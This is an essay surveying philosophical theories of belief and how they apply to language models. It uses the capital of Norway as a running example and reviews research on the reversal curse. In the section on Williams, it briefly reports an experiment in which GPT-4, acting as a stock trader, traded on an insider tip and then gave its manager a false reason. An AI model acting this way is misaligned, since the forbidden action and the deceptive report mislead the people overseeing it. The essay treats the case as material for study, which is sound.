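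Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Norway's capital, and a ticket is worth 1 if it takes her there and 0 otherwise. A ticket to Bergen is worth 1 in possibilities 2 and 3 and 0 in the rest. The other tickets also have a constant value within each cell of the question about Norway, so the belief that answers this question guides her booking. Now suppose she has to write the right country next to "Oslo" on a quiz sheet. "Denmark" is correct in possibility 2 but not in 3, though both are in the same cell of the question about Norway. This choice therefore raises the question about Oslo instead, and she may have no belief that answers it.

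### How the answers hang together

If beliefs were unrelated to each other, this account would be little better than a list of responses. Yalcin's later version leaves the relations between answers very loose. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, applies that version to Robert Stalnaker's example of an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler did it but has never considered the chauffeur. The detective can be decided on whether the butler did it but undecided between the butler, the chauffeur and someone else.

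Hoek also connects a person's answers to different questions. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one, as a date settles the month. Someone who believes an answer to the larger question must also believe whatever it implies about the smaller one. And if she has any view on the larger question, that view must include her answer to the smaller one. Abby, for example, thinks that Rio and São Paulo are the two biggest cities in Brazil but doesn't know which is bigger. Her view on which city is the biggest must then be that it is one of those two, with neither ruled out.

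It follows that views on two overlapping questions must agree on the part they share. A person with a view on the capitals of Europe and a view on the capitals of Asia can't have Istanbul as the capital of Turkey in one and Ankara in the other. Views that don't overlap may still be connected through others that do, which is why Hoek calls them a web rather than separate fragments. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (2024) presents this as a standard of rationality that ordinary people can meet. Someone who thinks it is 8:30 pm also thinks it is evening, but someone who thinks a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs need not have worked out that it holds 156.

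Reasoning adds links to the web. Hoek's Mandy guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When someone mentions Detroit, she remembers that Detroit alone had over 200 and raises her estimate. (In the experiment behind this example, one group of students gave a median estimate of 200 for Detroit, and another gave 100 for Michigan.) How many murders Detroit had and how many Michigan had are different questions, and neither is part of the other, so Mandy could believe that Detroit had over 200 without believing that Michigan did. When she thinks about the two together, she forms a view on the combined question, and from then on new information about Detroit will also change what she thinks about Michigan. She learns nothing new about the world, but she can apply her existing beliefs to more decisions.

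### Chip's security code

In *Idle Questions* (2024), Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek's connections require too much. The traditional picture of belief implies that people believe everything that follows from what they believe, which is known as the problem of logical omniscience. Hoek set out to avoid this problem, but Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal think his account still faces a version of it. For example, Chip knows by heart that the security code on his bank card is 107. Every possible code either is or isn't prime, so "Is the code prime?" is part of "What is the code?" On Hoek's account, Chip must therefore believe that his code is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime number, although he has never worked this out.

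They also turn Juliet's case against Hoek. When she dials 212-529, she seems to have a partial answer to the question of what Romeo's number is. Whether the number ends in 6300 is part of that question, and at home she showed that she believes it does. Hoek's rules combine the two beliefs, so she should know the whole number in the booth. Hoek could reply that she has a view only on how the number begins and none on the last four digits. That would explain why she can't recall any of those four, but not the case where she remembers that the last digit is a zero and can't recall the three before it.

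Kipper and colleagues consider three replies to their objections. The first is that Chip believes his code is prime but doesn't believe that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. But Chip understands the sentence, and if he wanted a prime code for security, he would care about the number, not the sentence. The second is to allow impossible situations, such as one where 107 isn't prime. That would also allow situations where it is 5 July but not July, so the month would no longer be part of the date and the web would lose its connections. The third is to drop the connections, but Hoek derives them from his principle about belief and action, so he would have to give that up too. Kipper and colleagues point out that his proof of the rule that causes trouble for Juliet depends on a questionable assumption, so he might be able to drop that rule alone. He would then need another explanation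 of what Mandy gains by reasoning.

Chip's case involves calculation, which naming the capital of Norway doesn't require. Juliet's case is more relevant because it suggests that even people with a partial answer to a question may fail to draw on what they believe.

Another objection is that Hoek ties belief too rigidly to action. Juliet might be able to recite Romeo's number when a friend asks for it but not when she has to dial it, is panicking, or hears loud music, though the question is the same each time. In an earlier paper, *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, the same three philosophers add that Chip might recall his code in a multiple-choice test but not when he has to fill in a blank. They suggest that beliefs, like other dispositions, depend on normal conditions, just as a struck match lights only if there is oxygen. Hoek might reply that beliefs would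 then be too unreliable to explain what people do, but this reply seems weak, because people explain broken vases by their fragility, which also depends on normal conditions.

The earlier paper also ties a belief to the procedure that produces the behaviour. Most people check whether a number is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is even, so someone who believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will usually also believe that it is even. But someone who has memorised a list of the multiples of 6 might not believe that 294 is even.

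### Belief as a best guess

On another view, a belief is the believer's best guess at the answer to a question and doesn't require much confidence. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević, 2025) illustrates this with a marble drawn at random from an urn of 100, of which 45 are blue, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. If the question is what colour the marble is, it seems reasonable to think that it is blue, the most likely colour. If the question is whether it is blue, it seems reasonable to think that it isn't. The probabilities are the same, but the second question groups the other three colours into a single alternative, "not blue".

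Guesses still have to follow the probabilities. Mandelkern describes Ben Holguín's constraint that a guess that leaves one option open must also leave open every more likely option. If a marble is more likely to be blue than green, and more likely to be green than red, it is fine to think that it is blue, or that it is blue or green, but odd to think that it is green, or that it is blue or red. Mandelkern also raises the possibility that such judgments just reflect a mistake about probabilities.

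This view conflicts with Hoek's. On Hoek's account, anyone who believes that the marble is blue in answer to the question of what colour it is must also believe it in answer to the question of whether it is blue, because the second question is part of the first. The two views also explain different things. Juliet can't get at information she has, while someone guessing about the urn has all the information in view.

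### Which failures a model can be excused

Hoek's examples are about people, so applying his account to a language model is an inference. Applying it also requires treating the model's answer as a choice in which the correct answer is the better option. In 1991, Stalnaker doubted that the question-directed view of belief would work for agents in general, as opposed to "expert systems and people who staff information booths". A chatbot that only answers questions is similar to the cases he thought the view might suit.

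Model B in the first section gave "Oslo" as the capital of Norway 97 times out of 100, but gave "Norway" only 40 times when asked which country Oslo is the capital of. On Hoek's account, the model could believe that Oslo is the capital when the question is what Norway's capital is, and have no view when the question is which country Oslo is the capital of. A poor score on the reversed question would then show that the belief has a narrow use, not that the model lacks it.

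The case for belief also depends on what the wrong answers are. Wrong answers that vary between conversations look like guesses by a model with no view. If Model B named Denmark the other 60 times, the case would be weaker. Both questions partly concern whether Oslo is Norway's capital, so a settled answer of "Denmark" would contradict the belief about Norway on that point.

Model B's answers about Bergen are harder to reconcile with a belief that Oslo is the capital of Norway. It said "Yes" 58 times when asked whether Bergen is the capital. That question is part of "What is the capital of Norway?", and anyone who believes that the answer to the larger question is Oslo must believe that the answer to the smaller one is no. The best-guess view wouldn't help much either, because Model B said "Yes" to both Oslo and Bergen more often than not, and no single set of probabilities makes each of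 two rival cities more likely than not. That view could only explain a model that answered "Oslo" to the open question and "No" to "Is Oslo the capital?", which could happen if it gave Oslo a probability of 0.45 and every other city less, as with the blue marble. Kipper and colleagues' view leaves more room for Model B to have the belief, since a yes-or-no format might count as an abnormal condition for the model, but a tester would need some independent reason to think so.

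Failures on a reworded question would also count against belief on Hoek's account. "Which city is Norway's capital?" divides the possibilities in the same way as the original, so it is the same question. A choice that depends on the answer, such as booking the flight, raises the same question, so failures there would count too. A tester who treated every new wording as a new question could explain away any failure, and could attribute beliefs even to a printed list of questions and answers.

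## Choosing what counts as belief

A printed list of questions and answers can give the correct capital of Norway without believing anything. Philosophers disagree about what else a system needs in order to have beliefs. Some look at its behaviour, some at its internal states, and some at what those states are for. A tester has to choose a standard before testing, because the same results can show belief by one standard and leave the question open by another.

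### A machine that cannot lie

"Deciding to Believe", an essay that the philosopher Bernard Williams included in *Problems of the Self* (1973), lists five features of belief:

1. Beliefs aim at truth. They can be true or false, and to believe something is to believe that it is true.
2. The most direct way to express a belief is to assert what one believes.
3. People can believe things they don't assert and assert things they don't believe.
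4. Beliefs can rest on evidence, so that a person holds one belief because of another.
5. Together with a person's aims, beliefs explain what the person does.

Williams then imagines a machine with the first, second and fourth features. It prints messages and distinguishes what it asserts from what it supposes for the sake of argument. It picks up information through sensors and moves from some internal states to others by something like inference. A current chatbot with a camera and a search tool fits this description fairly well.

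According to Williams, this machine has only "B-states", which are much poorer than beliefs, because it can't be insincere. If its internal state is the one that goes with a flight at nine and it prints "ten", it has broken down. It hasn't tried to mislead anyone, because nobody has given it a way to do that. Williams thinks an assertion is sincere or insincere because of what the speaker believes, so full belief requires the ability to decide to keep quiet or say something else.

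But he does say that the machine can know things, such as when the aircraft leaves or where somebody left something, provided that its state is true and not by accident. Nearly all his examples are knowledge-wh. He thinks philosophers have tied knowledge too closely to belief because they imagine an examiner, who already has the answer and checks someone else's credentials. Usually we don't have the answer and want to find somebody who does. In another of his examples, a woman having an affair runs in and tells her lover, "He knows." It would be absurd for the lover to object that the man only heard it from the gossip next door and so has no good reasons.

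Williams would therefore reject the premise that whoever knows something believes it. On his view, a model that reliably answers "Oslo" could know what the capital of Norway is without believing that it is Oslo.

The condition seems too strict for people. If a brain injury left a woman unable to lie or keep her thoughts to herself, she would presumably still believe that Oslo is the capital of Norway, and she would still book her flights accordingly. It is hard to see why it should matter that she could lie when she learned her beliefs, though a defender of Williams could say it does. She may differ from the machine in having the fifth feature, since Williams never describes the machine as acting on its states to get what it wants.

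Making a current model produce a falsehood is easy, but that may not be enough to meet the condition. If a user asks a chatbot to play a guide who tells tourists that Bergen is the capital of Norway, the chatbot may not be lying, just as an actor who speaks a false line isn't. A better candidate comes from an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, traded on an insider tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

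To count this as a lie, a tester has to show that the model believed something other than what it said. Hofweber and colleagues point out that this requires a way to identify a model's beliefs apart from its text. If belief also requires the ability to lie, the test seems circular. Williams's own B-states offer a way to avoid this. The tester could first find an internal state that carries the information about Oslo and affects what the model does, then check whether that state persists while the model says "Bergen" to achieve some goal. A model that passed would meet Williams's condition, or come close to it, but the tester could no longer assume that its answers matched its beliefs.

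### Belief as the best explanation

People attribute beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head. Interpretationism, which the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, takes this practice as the standard for what counts as belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't need a particular internal part for each belief, and it doesn't need to be conscious.

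A belief explains behaviour only together with an aim. In an example from Williams, a man strides onto a bridge. We can infer that he believes the bridge is safe if we assume he wants to stay out of the river, but not if we assume he wants to fall in. Similarly, a model's answer that Oslo is the capital of Norway is evidence of what it believes only if the model is trying to answer correctly. If it is trying to please a user who has just said that the capital is Bergen, its agreement shows very little about what it believes.

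Decision theory makes the idea precise. Bryan Wilder, in *Do LLMs Have Beliefs*, cites a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, on which an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it assigned a probability P(w) to each possibility w and a utility u(a, w) to each option a in that possibility, and then chose the option with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × u(a, w).

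If probabilities and utilities fit an agent's choices, the probabilities can count as its beliefs. Suppose an agent cares only about points, and a ticket gives 100 points if Oslo is the capital of Norway and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers the ticket to 80 points for certain, but prefers 95 points for certain to the ticket. Its credence that Oslo is the capital must then be between 0.80 and 0.95, and further choices would narrow the range. This is a credence in a proposition, unlike the probability of the token "Oslo". But if the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no probabilities and utilities fit its choices. A model with incoherent preferences may therefore have no credence in the answer at all, which is different from being unsure of it.

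Wilder recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* on how related ideas apply to language models. The title refers to a chatbot's aims, which an interpreter has to work out together with its beliefs.

One correct answer gives an interpretationist little evidence of belief, because many hypotheses explain it equally well. Bibliotechnism, as Lederman and Mahowald call it, is the view that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs of its own. On this view, the model's words get their meaning from people, just as the name "Shakespeare" in a printed copy of a biography refers to the poet because the biographer used it that way.

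Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that this alone doesn't refute the library view. A simple program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false and may be new, but it is meaningful because its name and structure both come from human text.

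New names for new things are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose a chatbot composes a tune, calls it "Fjellrev", and later compares "Fjellrev" with another tune. No one had used the name for that tune before, so its reference can't have come from the training text. If the chatbot has intentions, a simple explanation is that it meant the name to stand for the tune. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. A defender of the library view might reply that the user gives the name its reference by reading it that way, though this is less convincing if the chatbot uses the name only in notes for itself. The example doesn't show that a model believes any particular answer, since a library could also supply an answer like "Oslo".

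Katja Maria Vogt (2024), in *Do AIs have beliefs?*, raises the more general worry that talk of an AI system's mental states may look like the best explanation but be only a metaphor. An interpretationist can answer that, if the explanation is good enough, there is no further fact about whether the system has beliefs. This makes belief easy to attribute. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. The usual reply is that we can explain a thermostat just as well by describing how it works, while nobody can predict a chatbot's answers by working through billions of weights. Lederman and Mahowald accept that very simple creatures may have beliefs. This may not matter much to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, since they want a good prediction.

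### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists compare beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react as extraverts do, whatever is going on in her brain. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, treats belief the same way. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, in his example, tends to say so when asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted on seeing them, and think less of the taste of a friend who wears them. On his view, having the belief is just having these tendencies. They hold only other things being equal, so a believer may keep quiet if her friend is proud of the purchase.

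The argument for this standard is that it tracks what people care about. Schwitzgebel imagines beings who act, feel and reason as we do but are very different inside. If we decided that they only "schmelieve" things rather than "believe" them, we would soon want a third word for what we share with them, and that word would be the useful one. We would also have to use it for new acquaintances until we knew what was inside them.

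Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions includes conscious experiences, such as surprise and inner speech. A system without any experiences could at best be an in-between case, with some important parts of the pattern and not others. Because researchers are unlikely to agree soon on whether AI systems are conscious, he also defines *belief\**, which leaves consciousness out. Applied to Norway, his conditions say that a language model might believe\* that Oslo is the capital if

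- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know;
- it combines the fact with other things it believes\* to draw obvious conclusions when they matter to its answer; and
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

Schwitzgebel found that models of early 2025 didn't generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and gave the atomic number as 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well do better on such questions. He thought the models of the time were already stable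 enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, to count as having beliefs\*.

The idea of an in-between case is useful for describing Model B, which usually gives "Oslo" as the capital of Norway but also tends to agree that Bergen is. A dispositionalist can say which of the dispositions Model B has and which it lacks, without deciding whether it really believes that Oslo is the capital. The drawback is that two testers with the same results can reach different verdicts. Schwitzgebel regards this vagueness as an advantage, because he thinks how much of the pattern is enough for belief should depend on the purpose.

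Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that dispositionalism is unscientific, since a science of belief should look for the underlying mechanism. Schwitzgebel answers that studying the mechanism in humans produces a science of humans, which can't settle whether a machine or an alien has beliefs. He also argues that people can act "because" of what they believe without beliefs being inner causes, just as a glass can break because it is fragile, though fragility is a disposition. These are good replies about how to define belief. But a tester also has to predict how a model will answer questions nobody has tried, and knowing the mechanism could help with that.

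### Belief as a state inside the system

According to representationalism, a believer has an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the role of a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) accordingly ask first whether language models have internal representations of the world, and then whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for those representations to count as beliefs.

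They take five conditions on representation from existing theories. A state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Its structure should mirror the structure of what it represents, and it should result from a process of selection, such as evolution.

Their main example for the first two is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to guess from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board, because a probe might have learned to work out the board from activations that record only the moves. So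 the researchers changed the activations to represent a different disc on a square. The model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, which suggests that it was using its representation of the board.

The evidence for the other conditions comes from several models. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network first memorised sums in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap round as on a clock), then learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to describe the 1's position. After examples that used only north and east, the model could also answer correctly for south and west, as if it had a map of how the directions relate. Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as the process of selection.

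They answer the objection that a system that learns only to predict text has no need to represent the world by pointing to Othello-GPT, which learned only to predict moves but still represented the board. They also note that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, and that later work traced part of the model's skill to a patchwork of rules of thumb. A representation of 64 squares is strong evidence that prediction *can* lead to representation, but weaker evidence about what a chatbot represents when it answers a question about Norway.

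Representation isn't enough for belief. Someone who wishes that Bergen were the capital also represents Bergen as the capital, without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look at how models act in games, and find behaviour that suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires would explain. On their account, a model that answers "Oslo" probably has representations of the world, but whether it has beliefs is still open. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions for calling a representation belief-like.

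Schwitzgebel thinks views of this kind risk ruling out unfamiliar believers because of how those believers are built. The views also raise questions that seem to have no answer, such as how many beliefs a person has stored. Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions avoid the first problem, since none of them mentions brains. The second is a problem only for someone who expects every belief to be stored as a separate item.

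### Belief as a state that is supposed to be true

Many philosophers say that beliefs aim at truth, but it isn't obvious what this means. Williams partly means that beliefs are true or false, but Harvard's *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a philosophy course handout, points out that the same holds for what people imagine. Hofweber and colleagues therefore use a stronger version, in which truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If a man imagines that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his imagining isn't defective just because it is false, but a false belief that he is the chef would be, even if it gave him confidence in the kitchen.

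By this standard, a model with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its internal states are there to help predict text, and a simple but inaccurate picture of the world could help more with this than an accurate one. Post-training that rewards truth can change what the states are for, and so can a camera that connects the model to its surroundings. Training text can also do this, but Hofweber and colleagues require that developers chose the text because it was true, so text that merely happens to be true isn't enough.

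On this account, two teams could train identical models on the same true text, one because the text was true and the other because it was cheap, and oddly only the first team's model would be a candidate for having beliefs. Yet the models would have the same weights and give the same answers to every question. A defender can reply that functions often depend on history, as when a heart is for pumping blood because of how hearts evolved. That may be right about functions, but a user who wants to know what to expect from the two models has no reason to treat them differently.

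Camila Hernandez Flowerman argues that if belief has any norm, even one that is only trivially part of the concept, the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs. She therefore disagrees with Hofweber and colleagues about whether training can give a model's states the right standard. If selection is enough to give a heart its function, it is hard to see why training could never give a model's states theirs. But training would not be enough for someone who thinks a believer must also be able to recognise its own mistakes as mistakes. David Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that belief has no special norms. He thinks that when people ought to believe something, the reasons are moral, personal or possibly aesthetic. If he is right, Flowerman's argument does not show that language models lack beliefs.

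If a model does aim at truth, its credences should also fit together. Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, which measures inaccuracy by the Brier score. The score is the sum of (t − c)² over all the propositions, where t is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and c is the credence in it. Lower scores are better. Model B had a credence of 0.71 that Oslo is the capital of Norway and 0.58 that Bergen is. The table compares these with credences of 0.56 and 0.44, which add up to 1.

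| If the capital is | Score for 0.71 and 0.58 | Score for 0.56 and 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Bergen | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| another city | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the capital is, so a believer that wants the truth has a reason to avoid the first pair even if it knows nothing about Norway. Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate whatever the truth is.

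Hofweber and colleagues exclude remarks like "I am quite sure that p" from the answers that determine a model's credence. If these remarks counted, they would help determine how confident the model is, and a tester couldn't check whether they report its confidence accurately.

Contradictory answers are hard to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself may be falling short of the truthfulness that its post-training rewarded, or it may be accurately matching contradictory text from its pretraining. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities seemed to be more incoherent when the text was more incoherent. A contradiction may therefore be better evidence of what was in a model's training text than of whether the model can have beliefs.

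### The model and the system around it

It also matters whether the standard is applied to the model or to the system built around it. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, draws this distinction in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where the bare model only assigns probabilities to the next token. If Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi, she might say that both knew. But the bare model has only the information that "Burundi" is likely to come next, and Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A word can be likely to come next without completing a statement of fact, as "little" is after "Twinkle, twinkle".

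Belief at least makes sense for the whole system, but Shanahan argues that nothing has beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world, which a simple chatbot can't do. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he gives the example of someone who goes to see whether a pot is full of water and comes back to report. He also explains that his claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and that he never meant that a model can't have beliefs because it is *just* a next-token predictor. He thinks the word becomes more appropriate as developers add images, web searches, the ability to run code and finally a body, real or simulated.

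Shanahan's requirement concerns a believer's general ability to find things out, not how it came by each belief. Hardly anyone has checked the capital of Norway in person. People believe it because a teacher or an atlas told them, and a chatbot's training text is the same kind of source. Many current chatbots can also search the web and change their answers after reading what they find, which places them well above the simple chatbot on his scale. When a tester compares answers from different conversations, it also matters whether the believer would be the model, one conversation or a character the model plays.

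### Attempts to settle the matter in advance

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's outputs are meaningless. They deny that a model could make up for its lack of intentions by deferring to how people use words, or that its words could get their meaning from their relations to one another. If they are right, the model can't assert anything, so it lacks Williams's second feature. But it could still have beliefs, just as a dog may believe that its owner is at the door without ever producing a meaningful sentence. An interpretationist would also ask for a reason to deny that models have intentions, since on that view the same behaviour is evidence for both intentions and beliefs.

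Other arguments try to explain away the appearance of a mind. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street discuss two kinds. One points out that a model's apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly. The other offers a different account of what causes the model's behaviour, such as its training to predict text. They conclude that neither is decisive, and they defend attributing undemanding mental states such as knowledge and belief to language models under certain conditions, though they are more cautious about consciousness. Neither kind of argument seems decisive about whether a model believes its answer on the capital of Norway. Failures on reworded questions count against belief only in the model that fails, and a tester has to find them first. The causal account, taken alone, repeats the redescription fallacy.

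In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers introduces a term that people can use without resolving these disputes. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Interpretationists think that a quasi-belief is a belief. Others can agree that a model quasi-believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway and still disagree about whether it really believes this. The term has much the same use as Schwitzgebel's belief\*.

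For a user deciding whether to rely on an answer, belief\* or quasi-belief is probably enough, because both concern what the model will do. Someone who suspects a model of hiding what it takes to be true also needs evidence from inside the model, since its answers might be the same whether or not it is hiding anything. The table lists the evidence that would satisfy each standard in the Oslo example.

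| Standard | Evidence that the model believes that Oslo is the capital of Norway |
|---|---|
| Full belief, for Williams | It can say "Bergen" to mislead someone, or choose to say nothing, while an internal state that carries the right answer stays in place |
| Interpretationism, and quasi-belief | The belief, together with plausible aims, explains its answers and choices better than memorised text does |
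| Belief\*, for Schwitzgebel | It gives the answer in many settings, draws the obvious conclusions, rarely denies it, and keeps to it until it gets new evidence |
| Full belief, for Schwitzgebel | All of that, and conscious experiences to match, such as surprise at a map that marks Bergen as the capital |
| Representationalism | An internal state carries the information, its answers change when a researcher alters that state, and it uses the state in pursuing goals |
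| Norm of truth, for Hofweber and colleagues | Its developers trained it in a way that rewards or selects for truth, and not only for likely text |
| Ordinary use of "belief", for Shanahan | The whole system can look for evidence about the world and changes what it says and does when it finds some |

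## Asking about the same fact from the other end or in other words

The fact that Oslo is Norway's capital is a poor choice for the first test, because a model's training data will include it in many orders and wordings. A less familiar fact works better, for example, that Vadsø is the administrative centre of Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county. The tester then takes four steps.

1. Ask which town is the administrative centre of Finnmark, and ask which county has Vadsø as its administrative centre.
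2. Put both questions in several other wordings that ask for exactly the same thing.
3. Ask each version many times, in a new conversation each time and with web search switched off.
4. Do the same with facts the model probably lacks, to see how often it is right by guessing.

Someone who believes that Vadsø is the administrative centre of Finnmark believes a single proposition, which answers both "What is the administrative centre of Finnmark?" and "Which county has Vadsø as its administrative centre?" If a model has only learned to produce "Vadsø" after a question about Finnmark, that doesn't help it answer the second question. Failing to answer it isn't conclusive evidence that the model has no belief, though, since on Hoek's account these are different questions and the model might have a belief that answers only one of them.

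The fourth step matters because one direction can be easier to guess than the other. Norway has only fifteen counties but hundreds of towns and villages, so a county is easier to guess than a town. The reverse question also needs a single right answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce a valid reversal. For example, Vadsø is in only one county, Finnmark, but "Which town is in Finnmark?" has many correct answers.

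### Tom Cruise's mother

In 2023, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this kind of failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, giving 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it for a child of the parent in each pair, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs.

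The drop is larger than these figures suggest, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right from the other end. The scoring was also generous, since GPT-4 had ten tries at each reverse question and passed if at least one was right. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten would pass 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so a tester should count how often the model is right.

Llama-1 models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. They had no post-training that could have taught them to avoid questions about private individuals, as GPT-4 might have been doing.

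Nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, so Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained GPT-3 models further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For some facts the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. Given a description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, and 0% of the time if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the same set.

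GPT-3 could reverse the same statements almost perfectly when they were in its context window, but it could not make the same inference from what it had learned in training. The tester therefore needs to ask the reverse question in a new conversation, because a model that has just written that Vadsø is the administrative centre of Finnmark can work out the reverse answer from its own text.

The problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items appear very often and most appear rarely. Many facts will therefore appear only a few times in the training text, perhaps always in the same order.

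### Facts that models store but can't recall

More recent models do much better. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The article names the band first, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. If a simple reversal would have several answers, the reverse question includes an extra detail. For example, many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about one of them also names its director.

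They asked each question eight times at a temperature of 1 and graded it by

g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

leaving out replies that were only partly right or gave no answer. A model passed a question if g was above 0.5. They then defined two terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that supply the article's text up to the missing name.
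- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it, two direct and two reverse, without that text.

The first definition assumes that a model must have stored a fact if it can complete the original passage. By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall between a quarter and a third of them. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth, but it could recall only 63.3% of the stored facts in the first group, compared with 84.6% in the second.

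Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, which start from the same end of the fact as the article does. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. When the larger models failed at least one kind of question about an encoded fact, they failed only the reverse questions in 40–50% of cases and both kinds in another 15–30%. In the remaining cases, at least a fifth, they failed only the direct questions.

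The gap disappeared when the models only had to pick the answer from four options. Nine of them did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

A model can pick the right answer from a list even if it has learned the link in only one direction. If it can get from a band to its bassist but not back, it can still work out which of four bands Bobby Paterson helped to form by taking each band in turn and seeing which one leads to him. Similarly, a schoolchild who has memorised a list of countries and their capitals can work out whether Oslo is the capital of Sweden, Denmark or Norway by running through the three countries until she gets to Oslo. Recognising the answer shows that the model has the information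 somewhere, but this is compatible with the tied-answer hypothesis.

Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap as well. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the difference from 9 points to 2. More guesses don't fully explain the gain. The models trained to reason became more consistent, and reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. In the Gemma 3 models from 4B up, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, reasoning made an occasional right answer more likely but a consistently right one less likely.

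Calderon and colleagues take the result to mean that reasoning helps a model find what it has stored. The result doesn't show how the model does this. GPT-5 might list some bands and check each in the familiar direction, or recall the original sentence and reverse it, as GPT-3 could when the sentence was in its prompt. Many people find the letter before R by reciting the alphabet from a few letters earlier. They still believe the answer is Q, so an indirect method is no reason to deny that a model believes something. But a tester should report scores with and without reasoning, because someone who uses the model for quick replies will get less accurate answers.

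### Word order or the meaning of the relation

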